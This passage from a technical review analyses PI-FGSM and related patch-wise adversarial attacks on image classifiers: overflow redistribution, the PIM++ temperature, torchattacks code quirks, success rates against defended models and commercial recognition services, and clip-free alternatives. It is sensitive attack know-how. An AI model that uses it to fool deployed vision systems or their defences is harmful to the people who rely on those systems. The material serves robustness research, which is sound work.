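Pushes are also very common, even if the gradient signs are pure noise. Suppose every sign in the first two iterations is a coin toss. For a pixel away from the border, the neighbours' total then depends on 16 tosses, two for each of its eight neighbours, and is zero only when exactly eight are positive. This happens with probability $\binom{16}{8}/2^{16}$, or about 20%, so the other 80% of these pixels get a full push.

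Two pixels side by side share four of their eight neighbours, so their totals have a correlation of 0.5, and they tend to be pushed in the same direction. The attack would therefore produce patches from random signs too. In Gao and colleagues' images of the perturbation, PI-FGSM has visibly larger patches than FGSM or I-FGSM. The images confirm that the kernel produces patches, but they can't show that the overflow marks important parts of the picture.

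### A running sum without a limit

The attack never clips the running sum, so the cut noise differs from the residual of the current step. If a pixel moves outward at every iteration and gets no push, its residual is 16 each time, but its cut noise grows from 16 to 32, 48 and so on, because the sum still contains all the earlier overflow.

Old overflow can therefore outlast the perturbation that produced it. Suppose a pixel's gradient points up for five iterations and then down for five, again with no push from its neighbours. The pixel reaches −16 at the seventh iteration, but its running sum, which had climbed to 80, is still 48, so its cut noise is $+32$. For two iterations, the pixel sits at the lower bound while its cut noise helps push its neighbours up.

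Pushes are also added to the running sum, so neighbours can build up each other's totals. If two adjacent pixels have upward gradients throughout and push each other from the second iteration onwards, each sum grows by 32 per iteration. By the tenth iteration, each pixel has cut noise of 272, compared with 16 for a pixel that has only just overflowed. A neighbour that has been overflowing for many iterations can therefore outweigh a pixel's other seven neighbours if those seven have all just overflowed in the opposite direction.

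This makes established patches hard to undo. Suppose that all nine gradients in the nine-pixel image point down at the third iteration. Clipping alone would bring every pixel to 0 or −16. With the push, four pixels (the top row and the left pixel of the middle row) stay at $+16$, because the upward push cancels the downward step in each of them. The push and the step also cancel in the running sum, so the same cancellation can recur at the next iteration. Cut noise of the opposite sign from outside the patch can end it, and in this grid cut noise from the lower rows would do so at the fourth iteration if the gradients kept pointing down. Inside a large patch, the cancellation could continue until the attack ends.

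Ignoring the current gradient in this way makes the attack somewhat less accurate on the surrogate. This may matter little if the aim is to fool another model, but it is a different effect from saving gradient that clipping would waste.

An overflow can also affect pixels beyond the kernel. The attack adds each push to the running sum after computing $C$, so the push can contribute to a neighbour's overflow only at the next iteration. In the grid, the centre pixel's two gradient signs cancelled, but the push left its running sum at 16. One more upward step would raise the sum to 32 and make the pixel overflow, and the resulting pushes could reach the bottom left corner, two rows from the original overflow.

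A pixel's influence therefore spreads by at most the kernel's radius per iteration. With $\beta = 10$, overflow starts at the second of ten iterations and can reach 9 pixels with a 3 by 3 kernel, 27 with a 7 by 7 kernel and 90 with a 21 by 21 kernel. These are upper limits because every pixel along the way has to overflow in turn.

### Why neighbours?

Gao and colleagues expect patches to help because discriminative regions are clustered and differ between models, and because overflow probably indicates where those regions are. They add that the features a network extracts at one pixel depend on the surrounding pixels.

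The paper gives another reason for using patchy perturbations, which doesn't involve discriminative regions. Some victim models take smaller images than the surrogate, so the attacker has to resize the picture, which blends adjacent pixels. Adjacent values of $+16$ and $-16$ average to zero, while two values of $+16$ stay at $+16$, so a patchy perturbation should survive resizing better.

To support the claim that models rely on different regions of an image, Gao and colleagues cite *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019), which compared heat maps of the regions that seven models relied on. The three normally trained models had similar maps, but the four defended models relied on different regions from those three. This supports the argument for attacks on defended models but gives little support to the argument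 for transfer from one normally trained model to another. For that case, Gao and colleagues offer an illustration with the maps of Inception v3 and DenseNet-161.

The maps are also weak evidence that the important pixels are clustered. Both teams computed them with variants of class activation mapping, which typically uses the network's last convolutional layer. In Inception v3 that layer produces an 8 by 8 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the picture. The resulting map will show smooth blobs even if the important pixels are scattered.

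Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, provide better support for patches themselves. They noticed that neighbouring pixels are more alike in perturbations made directly on adversarially trained models than in those made on normally trained models. They trained a small module to turn the gradient of a normally trained model into a perturbation of this kind. The module divides the picture into regions fixed in advance, such as vertical strips, and ties together the values inside each region. These perturbations raised the error rates of nine defences by an average of 21.6 percentage points.

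But the trained module produced almost the same pattern for every image, and Li and colleagues then used one fixed pattern for all of them, which can't follow the discriminative regions of each image. Their result suggests that defended models are sensitive to patches in general, but it gives no reason to think that overflow is a good guide to where the patches should go.

Counting how often pixels overflow inside and outside a model's highlighted regions would directly test the link between overflow and discriminative regions.

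An attacker can also make patches without any overflow. Dong and colleagues average the loss over copies of the image shifted by up to ten pixels in each direction. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to slightly shifted images, so this is roughly equivalent to smoothing one gradient with a kernel:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x^t,y)\big).$$

Here the kernel includes the pixel itself and acts on the gradient before the sign is taken, so larger gradients have more weight and neighbours can reverse a pixel's step as early as the first iteration. In PI-FGSM, the kernel acts on sums of past steps and pushes, which contain no information about gradient magnitudes.

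### The targeted version

Gao and colleagues designed PI-FGSM for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks are harder because the image must end up in one particular class's region. In *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that larger steps also helped targeted transfer, but worried that they could move an image back out of the target region. They call this underfitting, and point out that targeted attacks with one step of the full size $\epsilon$ almost never work. Smaller steps would help, but would require more iterations.

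Their alternative, PIM++, keeps the large steps and changes the loss. Targeted attacks usually employ several surrogates, and PIM++ averages their logits, the raw scores that a model gives each class before converting them into probabilities. It then divides the averages $l_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/\tau}} .$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The attack computes its gradient from these softened probabilities and changes the image to lower the loss for the target class.

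Gao and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the temperature $\tau$ with five models that classify an image as either "scale" (the target) or "dung beetle" (the true label). One model gives the target a logit of 20, and the others give it 2, 1, 1 and 1. All five give the true label 3. Four of the five models therefore classify the image as "dung beetle", but the average logit is 5 for the target and 3 for the true label, so the target's probability is 0.88 and the loss is small. At $\tau = 10$ the probability falls to 0.55, so the loss is larger and, in their view, pushes the image harder towards the target.

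For a sign step, this explanation can't be right as it stands. The gradient of the loss for target $t$ is

$$\nabla J = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i\ne t} p_i\,\nabla(l_t - l_i).$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the temperature changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. A sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the attack in the example would take the same step at $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 10$. The temperature also doesn't make the attack focus on the four models that the image has yet to fool, because each model keeps the same weight in the averaged logits.

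With many classes, the temperature does change the direction. If one non-target class has a logit 2 higher than another, its weight in the sum is 7.4 times as large at $\tau = 1$, 3.8 times at $\tau = 1.5$ and 1.2 times at $\tau = 10$. An attack with a higher temperature therefore moves the image away from many classes at once, while one with a lower temperature concentrates on the nearest rival. The higher temperature could well help against a victim whose nearest rival class is a different one.

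Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, explain the benefit of temperature without reference to large steps. They attacked 50 images on a ResNet-50 and tracked the margin, the gap between the target's logit and those of the other classes. With the ordinary loss, the margin rose for a few iterations and then levelled off, because the gradient becomes very small once the target's probability is near 1. Dividing the logits by $\tau$ means the margin must be about $\tau$ times as large before this happens, and at temperatures of 5 and 20 it kept growing. A shrinking gradient wouldn't by itself affect a sign step unless the values became too small for the computer to represent, so the change of direction probably contributes here too.

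In tests by Gao and colleagues, the temperature did not help at $\beta = 1$ but clearly helped at $\beta = 3$. They interpret this as a balance between large steps, which underfit, and temperature, which overfits. Weng and colleagues' account may also explain the result, since the twenty steps of 0.8 at $\beta = 1$ could end before the margin levels off.

The temperature also seems to help only with several surrogates. Gao and colleagues attacked a picture of a food market using Inception v3 alone, with "bearskin" as the target. PIM++ raised that model's confidence in the target from 99.93% to 100%, but on a ResNet-101 not used in the attack, confidence in the true label rose from 45.55% to 89.66%. With five surrogates and 1,000 images, a temperature of 1.5 cut the total loss on the surrogates by 71%, but cut the loss on a sixth model, which wasn't used to make the images, by only 11%.

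Gao and colleagues fixed $\tau$ at 1.5, although 2.5 was often better against normally trained victim models. The right value depends on the surrogate model. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) finds 5 suitable for a ResNet-50 and 10 for a DenseNet-121. It proposes normalising the logits so that the attacker doesn't have to choose $\tau$.

PIM++ also changes the redistribution. It sets the push to 0.8 of the step, so a pixel whose neighbours oppose it still moves by a fifth of a step, which prevents the deadlock inside patches. The published algorithm has no line that adds the push to the running sum, so a pixel's cut noise depends only on its own gradient signs, and one overflowing pixel no longer affects the next through the sums.

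### The torchattacks code

Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, includes a version of PI-FGSM that follows the algorithm closely. It adds the push to both the running sum and the image, never clips the sum, and defaults to ten iterations with $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 16/255$.

The two-dimensional formula for the kernel does not specify how to treat colour, but the code filters red, green and blue separately. Excess in a pixel's red value can therefore change the red values of neighbouring pixels, but it has no direct effect on the green or blue values of any pixel.

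Other choices are narrower than in the paper. The kernel is always 3 by 3, and $\gamma$ always equals the enlarged step. A user can't select the 7 by 7 or 21 by 21 kernels that Gao and colleagues chose for defended models, or their smaller pushes, without editing the code. The constructor also accepts a momentum value and a probability of transforming the input, with defaults of 1.0 and 0.7. The update uses neither, so changing them has no effect. (The usage example in the documentation would fail, because it passes the bound as `eps` and the constructor expects `max_epsilon`.)

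The library's Torchattacks class for PIM++ differs more from its source. It uses the push of 0.8 and, like the published algorithm, leaves it out of the running sum. But it never divides the logits by a temperature, which is the feature Gao and colleagues introduced PIM++ to add. It also smooths the gradient with a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel before taking the sign. The kernel gives about 96% of the weight to the pixel itself, so smoothing will rarely change a sign unless the pixel's gradient is very small compared with its neighbours'.

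## What redistribution does to success rates

PI-FGSM modifies I-FGSM by enlarging the step and pushing the neighbours of overflowing pixels. Comparing the two attacks therefore shows only the combined effect of both changes, but results for different values of the push $\gamma$ can be used to estimate the effects separately.

### The 2020 experiments

Gao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with $\epsilon = 16$ and ten iterations. I-FGSM took steps of 1.6, while PI-FGSM took steps of 16 and redistributed the clipped excess in pushes of 16. DenseNet-161 mislabelled 20.7% of the I-FGSM images made on Inception v3, 41.4% of the FGSM images and 61.7% of the PI-FGSM images. Inception v3 itself mislabelled all of the I-FGSM and PI-FGSM images and 80.9% of the FGSM images.

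MI-FGSM, a stronger baseline, adds momentum to I-FGSM by stepping along the sign of an accumulated gradient. Gao and colleagues report that PI-FGSM improves success on normally trained models by 3.7 percentage points on average, which matches the average gain over MI-FGSM across all 20 surrogate-victim pairs. Four of these are white-box pairs on which both attacks nearly always succeed. Without them, the average gain is 15.1 points on DenseNet-161 and only 1.1 points on the other victims. A success rate near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

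The advantage is clearer on ensemble adversarially trained models. Against one such Inception v3, images made on the normally trained Inception v3 succeeded 39.3% of the time with PI-FGSM, 21.9% with MI-FGSM, 16.8% with FGSM and 11.7% with I-FGSM. Making the images on four surrogates at once raised the success rate to 61.0% for PI-FGSM and 26.2% for I-FGSM. The feature-denoising group mostly resisted these images. PI-FGSM succeeded on 6.0% to 8.7% of them after subtracting the models' clean errors, and I-FGSM on less than 1%.

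Other techniques provide some of the same advantage. Gao and colleagues also added either momentum or the patch-wise update to an attack that already used random image transformations and gradient smoothing. On the ensemble adversarially trained models, the patch-wise version did better than the momentum version by an average of 2.1 points with one surrogate, and by 7 to 8 points with four.

They also appear to have chosen the step size, push and kernel size on the same 1,000 images they used for the final comparisons. This probably favours PI-FGSM slightly. It matters for margins of one or two points, but it can't explain a margin of 20.

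### Separating the push from the larger step

In *Supplementary Materials*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the push by keeping PI-FGSM's step at 16 and raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 16. The average success rate on eight victim models rose from 24.5% to 46.2%. The table shows the results for seven of these models beside the I-FGSM and FGSM results from the main paper, all for images made on Inception v3. "Ens." marks ensemble adversarial training, and the number after it distinguishes two Inception models trained this way.

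| Victim | I-FGSM | FGSM | Step 16, $\gamma = 1$ | Step 16, $\gamma = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 29.6% | 38.0% | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.4% | 33.1% | 28.7% | 46.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.3% | 33.9% | 33.8% | 52.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 20.7% | 41.4% | 36.5% | 60.2% |
| Inception v3, ens. 3 | 11.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 40.2% |
| Inception v3, ens. 4 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
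| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. | 5.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 29.6% |

A push of 1 is small beside a step of 16, so the $\gamma = 1$ column is close to the result of the larger step alone. On the four normally trained victim models, the larger step raises average success from 22.5% to 34.6%, and the full push raises it to 54.9%. On the three ensemble adversarially trained victim models, the larger step raises the average only from 9.8% to 11.2%, while the full push raises it to 36.5%. Redistribution therefore accounts for nearly all of PI-FGSM's gain on these defended models and more than half on the normally trained ones.

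This split is approximate because the sweep doesn't include $\gamma = 0$. In the main paper, Gao and colleagues compare PI-FGSM with an attack that only enlarges the step, using a range of step sizes, and find that adding the push improves transfer by a large margin. This agrees with the split above.

Success against defended models also seems to require a stronger push. By $\gamma = 8$, success had risen by 13.9 of its eventual 20.6 points on Inception v4, but by only 4.6 of 22.5 on the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Only the full push can cancel a pixel's opposing step, so it lets larger patches survive, and the defended models may be sensitive to these patches.

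The effect of redistribution is easier to see with momentum, because Gao and colleagues found that a larger step had no obvious effect on MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM alone has an average success rate of 48.6% on the four normally trained victim models. Adding the larger step and a push of 1 raises the average to 49.5%, and increasing the push to 16 raises it to 58.5%.

Redistribution also helps when the attack already smooths its gradients. When Gao and colleagues combined PI-FGSM with the translation-invariant smoothing of Dong and colleagues, average success on four adversarially trained models rose from 28.6% to 46.3% as $\gamma$ increased from 1 to 16. Redistribution evidently adds something that smoothing doesn't, although it may simply be making larger patches.

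More iterations make little difference on normally trained models. With the step fixed at 16, PI-FGSM's success rate averaged 55.2% after five iterations and 53.8% after thirty. On the first ensemble adversarially trained Inception v3 in the table, the rate rose from 33.6% after five iterations to 40.2% after ten, then levelled off at about 41%. PI-FGSM can't push any pixel until the second iteration, so a five-iteration attack has few iterations in which to build patches.

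### Settings that lower success

A stronger push can also make an attack worse. One example is PI-FGSM combined with input diversity, a technique that applies a random transformation to the image before computing each gradient. Another is PI-FGSM on Res152B, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 baseline without denoising modules. Gao and colleagues give these results:

| Attack and victim | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 4$ | $\gamma = 8$ | $\gamma = 16$ |
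|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity, Inception v4 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| Input diversity, DenseNet-161 | 49.5% | 60.3% | 59.2% | 57.9% |
| Input diversity, Inception-ResNet v2, ens. | 8.4% | 9.1% | 12.0% | 31.2% |
| Made on Res152B, average of three robust models | 70.7% | 70.0% | 61.6% | 58.5% |

The step size explains much of this. The supplement keeps the main paper's settings, in which the step is 4 for the two normally trained victims and for the attack on Res152B. At $\gamma = 4$, the push equals the step, and success has fallen by less than 3 points on Inception v4 and less than 1 point for Res152B. Most of the drop comes at larger values of $\gamma$, where a pushed pixel moves with its neighbours regardless of its own gradient. For the ensemble adversarially trained victim, the step is 16, so the push never exceeds it.

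With a larger push, white-box success on the Res152B surrogate fell from 88.6% to 77.7%, and transfer success against a feature-denoising ResNeXt fell from 62.0% to 50.2%. Only the smaller push transferred better than ordinary I-FGSM, which succeeded against that ResNeXt 56.8% of the time. Li and colleagues observed that perturbations made on a robust model already tend to be patchy. This may leave less for redistribution to add.

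With input diversity, the larger step probably accounts for most of the improvement on Inception v4. Input diversity alone succeeded on 54.2% of images. Enlarging the step from 1.6 to 4 and adding a push of 1 raised this to 72.9%, and stronger pushes added at most 0.3 points. The small push may also have contributed, since there is no result for the larger step without a push ($\gamma = 0$).

Larger kernels can lower success too. Gao and colleagues found that any kernel larger than 3 by 3 reduced transfer to normally trained models. On ensemble adversarially trained models, kernels larger than 7 by 7 added little benefit or lowered success. On the feature-denoising group, 21 by 21 was only slightly better than smaller kernels when the surrogate was normally trained, and 3 by 3 was best when the surrogate came from the same group. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained therefore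 can't be sure which kernel to use.

### Targeted attacks

In their PIM++ paper, Gao and colleagues tested targeted transfer with six normally trained models. They generated adversarial images on five models and attacked the sixth, using each model as the victim in turn. All iterative attacks ran for 20 iterations at $\epsilon = 16$. The average success rate was 6.4% for I-FGSM, 23.2% for input diversity, 41.4% for PI-FGSM and 45.9% for PI-FGSM++. The gain from PI-FGSM to PI-FGSM++ comes from the temperature, since both attacks used the same step, push and kernel.

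PI-FGSM also raised the average targeted success rate on the individual surrogates, from 80.7% with I-FGSM to 93.9%. Part of its advantage on the sixth model may therefore come from finding a perturbation that works on more of the surrogates at once.

The averages combine very different success rates for different victims. PI-FGSM succeeded on 53.0% to 57.7% of images against the three ResNets, but on only 25.6% to 30.3% against the three Inception-type models. When a ResNet was the victim, the other two were among the surrogates, which probably made transfer easier.

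*Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder version of the experiment with four normally trained models, using three as surrogates at a time. The average success rate was 14.4% for PI-FGSM and 0.8% for I-FGSM. Against ResNet-152, with no other ResNet among the surrogates, PI-FGSM succeeded on 4.2% of images, down from 54.9% in the earlier experiment. The step was also smaller, 8 instead of 16, so the choice of surrogates may not explain the whole difference.

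Zhang and colleagues also ran white-box targeted attacks on the three models in the feature-denoising group, where redistribution made almost no difference. The average success rate was 10.1% for I-FGSM and 10.9% for PI-FGSM. Their own method, which ranks pixels by gradient size and gives those with larger gradients a longer step, raised I-FGSM to 19.9% and PI-FGSM to 19.4%. On these models, using the gradient sizes that the sign function discards therefore helped far more than redistributing the clipped excess.

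Targeted attacks are sensitive to how the clipped excess is redistributed. Gao and colleagues report that enlarging the kernel from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cut PI-FGSM's success against ResNet-50 by about 20 points. Raising the push from 0.8 of the step to the full step also lowered success significantly, perhaps because cancelled steps do more harm when the attack has to reach one particular class.

### Larger perturbations at the same epsilon

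PI-FGSM might transfer better simply because it changes the image more. A perturbation within $\epsilon = 16$ can change most pixels by 5 or all of them by 16. A common measure of the overall change is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change. It equals the L2 length of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and it can't exceed $\epsilon$ because no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

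*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compares seven attacks that turn gradients into steps in different ways, including plain gradient steps, momentum and the optimiser Adam. The adversarial images were made on four surrogates and tested on nine victims, all at $\epsilon = 16$. PGD's perturbations had an RMSE of about 7, and those of its momentum versions about 12. Changing the loss to reward larger perturbations improved transfer for every attack. When each attack was instead stopped at an RMSE of 15, almost all transferred about equally well.

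Results on commercial systems support the same conclusion. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested images from 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on the image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. Transfer correlated far more strongly with L2 length than with the L-infinity norm. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison by Chen and colleagues, because attacks with different L2 lengths also differ in other ways.

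Neither study included PI-FGSM, but redistribution probably does make its perturbations larger. With random gradient signs and steps of $\epsilon$, clipping alone leaves 67% of pixels at the bound and the rest at zero, so the RMSE is $0.82\epsilon$, or 13.1. Now add a push of $\epsilon$ that is upward 40% of the time, downward 40% and absent 20%, which are the odds for the second iteration of a 3 by 3 kernel. Treat the pushes as independent of the pixel's own sign and position. A pixel at zero then stays there with probability 0.4, and a pixel at the bound returns to zero with probability 0.1. If $z$ is the long-run share of pixels at zero,

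$$z = 0.4z + 0.1(1-z),$$

which gives $z = 1/7$. About 86% of pixels are now at the bound, and the RMSE is $0.93\epsilon$, or 14.8. Raising $\gamma$ therefore changes the size of the perturbation as well as its pattern, and some of the gain in the $\gamma$ sweep may come from size.

But perturbation size can't explain all of the gain in success rate. FGSM already moves nearly every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so PI-FGSM can't have a meaningfully larger RMSE, yet FGSM succeeded much less often on every victim in the table above. On the ensemble adversarially trained models, FGSM averaged 13.6%, compared with 36.5% for PI-FGSM with the full push. The comparison doesn't show that patches are responsible, because FGSM uses one gradient and PI-FGSM uses ten. A better baseline would be a ten-step attack without patches, at the same RMSE as PI-FGSM.

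### Patches at equal size

The experiments by Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of patches. Their regionally homogeneous perturbation and FGSM both move every pixel by $\epsilon$ times a sign, so the two have the same L2 length apart from clipping to the valid pixel range. They report the increase in each victim's error rate over its error on clean images. With $\epsilon = 16$ and Inception v3 as the surrogate, the increases were:

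| Defence | FGSM | Regionally homogeneous perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ens. 3 | 10.0 points | 32.5 points |
| HGD denoiser | 2.8 points | 26.8 points |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.8 points | 23.3 points |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Feature denoising | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |

At equal size, patches clearly help against the first three defences but make almost no difference against the last two. At $\epsilon = 32$, they also help against those two, raising the error by about 25 points, compared with 13 for FGSM.

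Li and colleagues also tested a perturbation that uses no gradient. They divided the image into vertical strips and shifted each strip's pixel values by $+16$ or $-16$ at random. This raised the error rate of the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 by 14.0 points. FGSM raised it by only 6.9 points, although it used the gradient at every pixel, and the trained perturbation raised it by 24.6. Random stripes therefore had more than half the trained perturbation's effect on this model.

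Random strips contain no information about the discriminative parts of an image, and Li and colleagues found that horizontal, diagonal and grid-shaped regions worked about as well as vertical ones. The defended models therefore seem vulnerable to patches almost anywhere in the image, whether or not overflow marks the discriminative parts.

These results don't explain the gains on normally trained models, because all nine victim models in the experiment were defended. On normally trained models, PI-FGSM works best with the smallest kernel that Gao and colleagues tried, so large uniform regions are unlikely to explain the gains there.

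### Smooth noise and resizing

Patches also contain more low-frequency noise, meaning noise that changes gradually across the image, but being patchy and being low-frequency are different properties. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) describes an attack that tiles concentric circles, squares or diamonds and adds only their high-frequency part to an image. These patterns consist of uniform regions, but the attack uses their sharp edges. PI-FGSM's patches can also have sharp edges where $+16$ meets $-16$.

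Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the effect of frequency directly, using images from the same 2017 competition and the same bound of 16 for untargeted attacks. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, to restrict a momentum attack's perturbations to certain frequencies. One version kept only the lowest frequencies, and others kept the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen ones. The low-frequency version always did best of these, so the benefit doesn't come just from having fewer values to search.

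The low-frequency attack transferred much better than the unrestricted one to an ensemble adversarially trained model, with or without any of four competition defences in front of it. It didn't improve transfer between normally trained models. Smoothing the perturbation with a 7 by 7 filter gave the same pattern. This matches PI-FGSM, where wider kernels help against ensemble adversarially trained models but not against normally trained ones.

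Smoothness therefore plausibly explains much of PI-FGSM's gain on defended models, but it doesn't explain well the gain of about 20 points on normally trained models. The experiment can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of patches, because low-frequency noise necessarily gives neighbouring pixels similar values. Sharma and colleagues also didn't match the L2 length of the perturbations. They found that the low-frequency ones were visible at $\epsilon = 16$, so two attacks with equal $\epsilon$ aren't necessarily equally hard to notice.

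Gao and colleagues made their images at 299 by 299 pixels, but DenseNet-161 takes 224 by 224, so the images had to be resized. They attribute their especially large gain on this model to the resizing, which weakens scattered noise more than patches.

The $\gamma$ sweeps give some support to this explanation. As the push rose from 1 to 16, PI-FGSM's success rate rose by 23.7 points on DenseNet-161 and by an average of 19.2 on the other three normally trained victims. With momentum, the gains were 14.3 and 7.3 points. With input diversity, the success rate rose by 8.4 points on DenseNet-161 but fell by an average of 16.2 on the others. DenseNet-161 benefited more each time, as one would expect if patches survive resizing better. But resizing can't explain the 19.2-point gain on the other three models, because they take images of the original size.

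*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) offers indirect evidence that smooth noise survives image processing. Its low-frequency attack consistently got past two defences, JPEG compression and reducing colour depth to three bits. However, the attack could query the defended model and adjust to the processing, which a transfer attack can't do. Also, neither defence involves resizing.

DenseNet-161 is also the only DenseNet among the victim models, so its architecture could be the reason for the larger gain. One test would be to shrink the adversarial images to 224 pixels and enlarge them again before feeding them to Inception v4. If resizing is the cause, the push should then help more on Inception v4 too.

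## Other ways to treat the bound, and how they compare

Instead of discarding the excess, an attacker can pass it to neighbouring pixels, parameterize the perturbation so that it cannot leave the epsilon ball, or let the image leave the ball and clip it once at the end. Other attacks keep the usual clip but change the step, which can change how much the clip removes.

### Perturbations that cannot leave the ball

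The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, use it to do without clipping. For a pixel with clean value $x_i$ on the 0–1 scale, they work out the lowest and highest perturbations that the ball and the valid pixel range allow:

$$l_i = -\min(x_i,\epsilon), \qquad u_i = \min(1-x_i,\epsilon).$$

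They then write the perturbation as

$$\delta_i = l_i + (u_i-l_i)\,\frac{\tanh(w_i)+1}{2}$$

and let the attack change $w_i$, which has no limits. Whatever value $w_i$ takes, $\delta_i$ stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$.

For a pixel of medium brightness, the formula reduces to $\delta_i = \epsilon\tanh(w_i)$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dw_i} = \epsilon\left(1-\frac{\delta_i^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

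which falls towards zero as the pixel approaches the bound. With $\epsilon = 16$:

| $w$ | Perturbation | Derivative, relative to $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 12.2 | 42% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 7% |
| 3 | 15.92 | 1% |
| 4 | 15.99 | 0.1% |

Under this scheme, the excess builds up in $w$. Suppose the attack raises $w$ from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, then lowers it at the same rate. The first two downward steps reduce the perturbation only from 15.99 to 15.4, whereas a clipped pixel would move back inside the bound on the first. Ordinary gradient steps move the pixel even more slowly, because the gradient with respect to $w$ includes the derivative of the perturbation, which shrinks as $w$ moves away from 0. At $w = 4$, a gradient that would have moved $w$ by 1 at the centre moves it by about 0.001.

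Liu and Lyu avoid the clip because it can leave the optimisation stuck in a flat region. This happens if the attacker differentiates through the clip, because a pixel beyond its limit then has zero gradient. PGD instead computes the gradient at the clipped image, where a saturated pixel still has a useful gradient, so the tanh formula arguably introduces the problem it is meant to remove. Liu and Lyu also divide each pixel's step by a running measure of its past gradient sizes. This can offset some of the fading of the gradient with respect to $w$, but it can't make $\delta$ respond more strongly to changes in $w$.

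Their attack, IDAA, also mixes regions of transformed images, so its results don't isolate the effect of tanh. In their targeted tests, with ten iterations and $\epsilon = 0.07$ (about 18/255), it succeeded on 99.5% of images against its ResNet-50 surrogate and 42.5% against a DenseNet-121. Wang and colleagues got much lower rates in their 2026 benchmark. With 300 iterations and $\epsilon = 16/255$, IDAA succeeded on only 34.3% of images against the ResNet-50 surrogate, while the eight other attacks all reached at least 84.4%. Pixels stuck near the bound could explain the low success rate on the surrogate, but so could differences in the settings or the code.

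Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018) used nearly the same formula in an earlier attack, described in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*. Each pixel starts at the centre of its allowed interval. With $\epsilon = 16$, a pixel with clean value 250 may range from 234 to 255, so it starts at 244.5 and can move 10.5 either way. They tried tanh, a sigmoid and a sine, and found similar results. Unlike the other two, the sine moves the pixel back from the edge of the interval when its variable goes too far.

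The paper's motivating example is an attempt to make a classifier label a picture of a guitar as a potpie without changing any pixel value by more than 4. An existing attack that ignored this limit reached 95% confidence, but clipping the finished image lowered it to 88%. The paper's attack reached 96%. This is one picture, and the comparison is with clipping at the end, not after every step as in PGD.

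Addad and colleagues made targeted images on an adversarially trained Inception v3, keeping the perturbations inside the ball. At $\epsilon = 16$, 99.1% of the images succeeded on that model, but none reached the target class on any of four other models.

In exact arithmetic, tanh never reaches the bound. But saved images have whole-number pixel values, so at $\epsilon = 16$ a perturbation of 15.6 rounds to 16. Addad and colleagues saved their images as PNG files before testing them, and Wang and colleagues recommend saving images in a standard format for all transfer attacks.

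### Moving towards a corner

The Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to optimise under constraints, also avoids any excess. At each step, it finds the point of the allowed set that is best for the linear approximation of the loss, and moves part of the way there. In the epsilon ball, that point is the corner $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so the perturbation becomes

$$\delta^{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\delta^t + \eta\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1 .$$

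The new perturbation is a weighted average of two perturbations already in the ball, so it is in the ball too. If both also keep the image within the valid pixel range, so does their average.

With $\epsilon = 16$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the perturbation of a pixel whose gradient always points up goes 4, 7, 9.25 and so on, reaching 15.1 after ten steps. Another upward step would add 0.2, while a downward step would subtract 7.8. Steps towards the bound shrink as the pixel gets closer to it, and steps away from it grow. If a random 90% of the signs point up, the perturbation averages $0.8\epsilon$ in the long run. Under clipped sign steps, the same pixel would spend most of its time at the bound.

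A common choice is to shrink $\eta$ as the attack proceeds. If $\eta$ is 1 at the first step, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first step gives the FGSM image and each later perturbation is the average of all the corners so far. After $T$ steps, the perturbation is the same function of the gradient signs as in I-FGSM with steps of $\epsilon/T$, so in both attacks a pixel saturates only if all $T$ of its gradient signs agree. The signs themselves will usually differ between the two attacks, because they compute their gradients at different images.

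*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents the ordinary iterative sign attack as a Frank–Wolfe method. The attack solves the same linear problem but adds the resulting step to the current image instead of moving the image towards the corner. This can take the image outside the ball, so each update ends with a projection, as in PGD.

### One clip at the end

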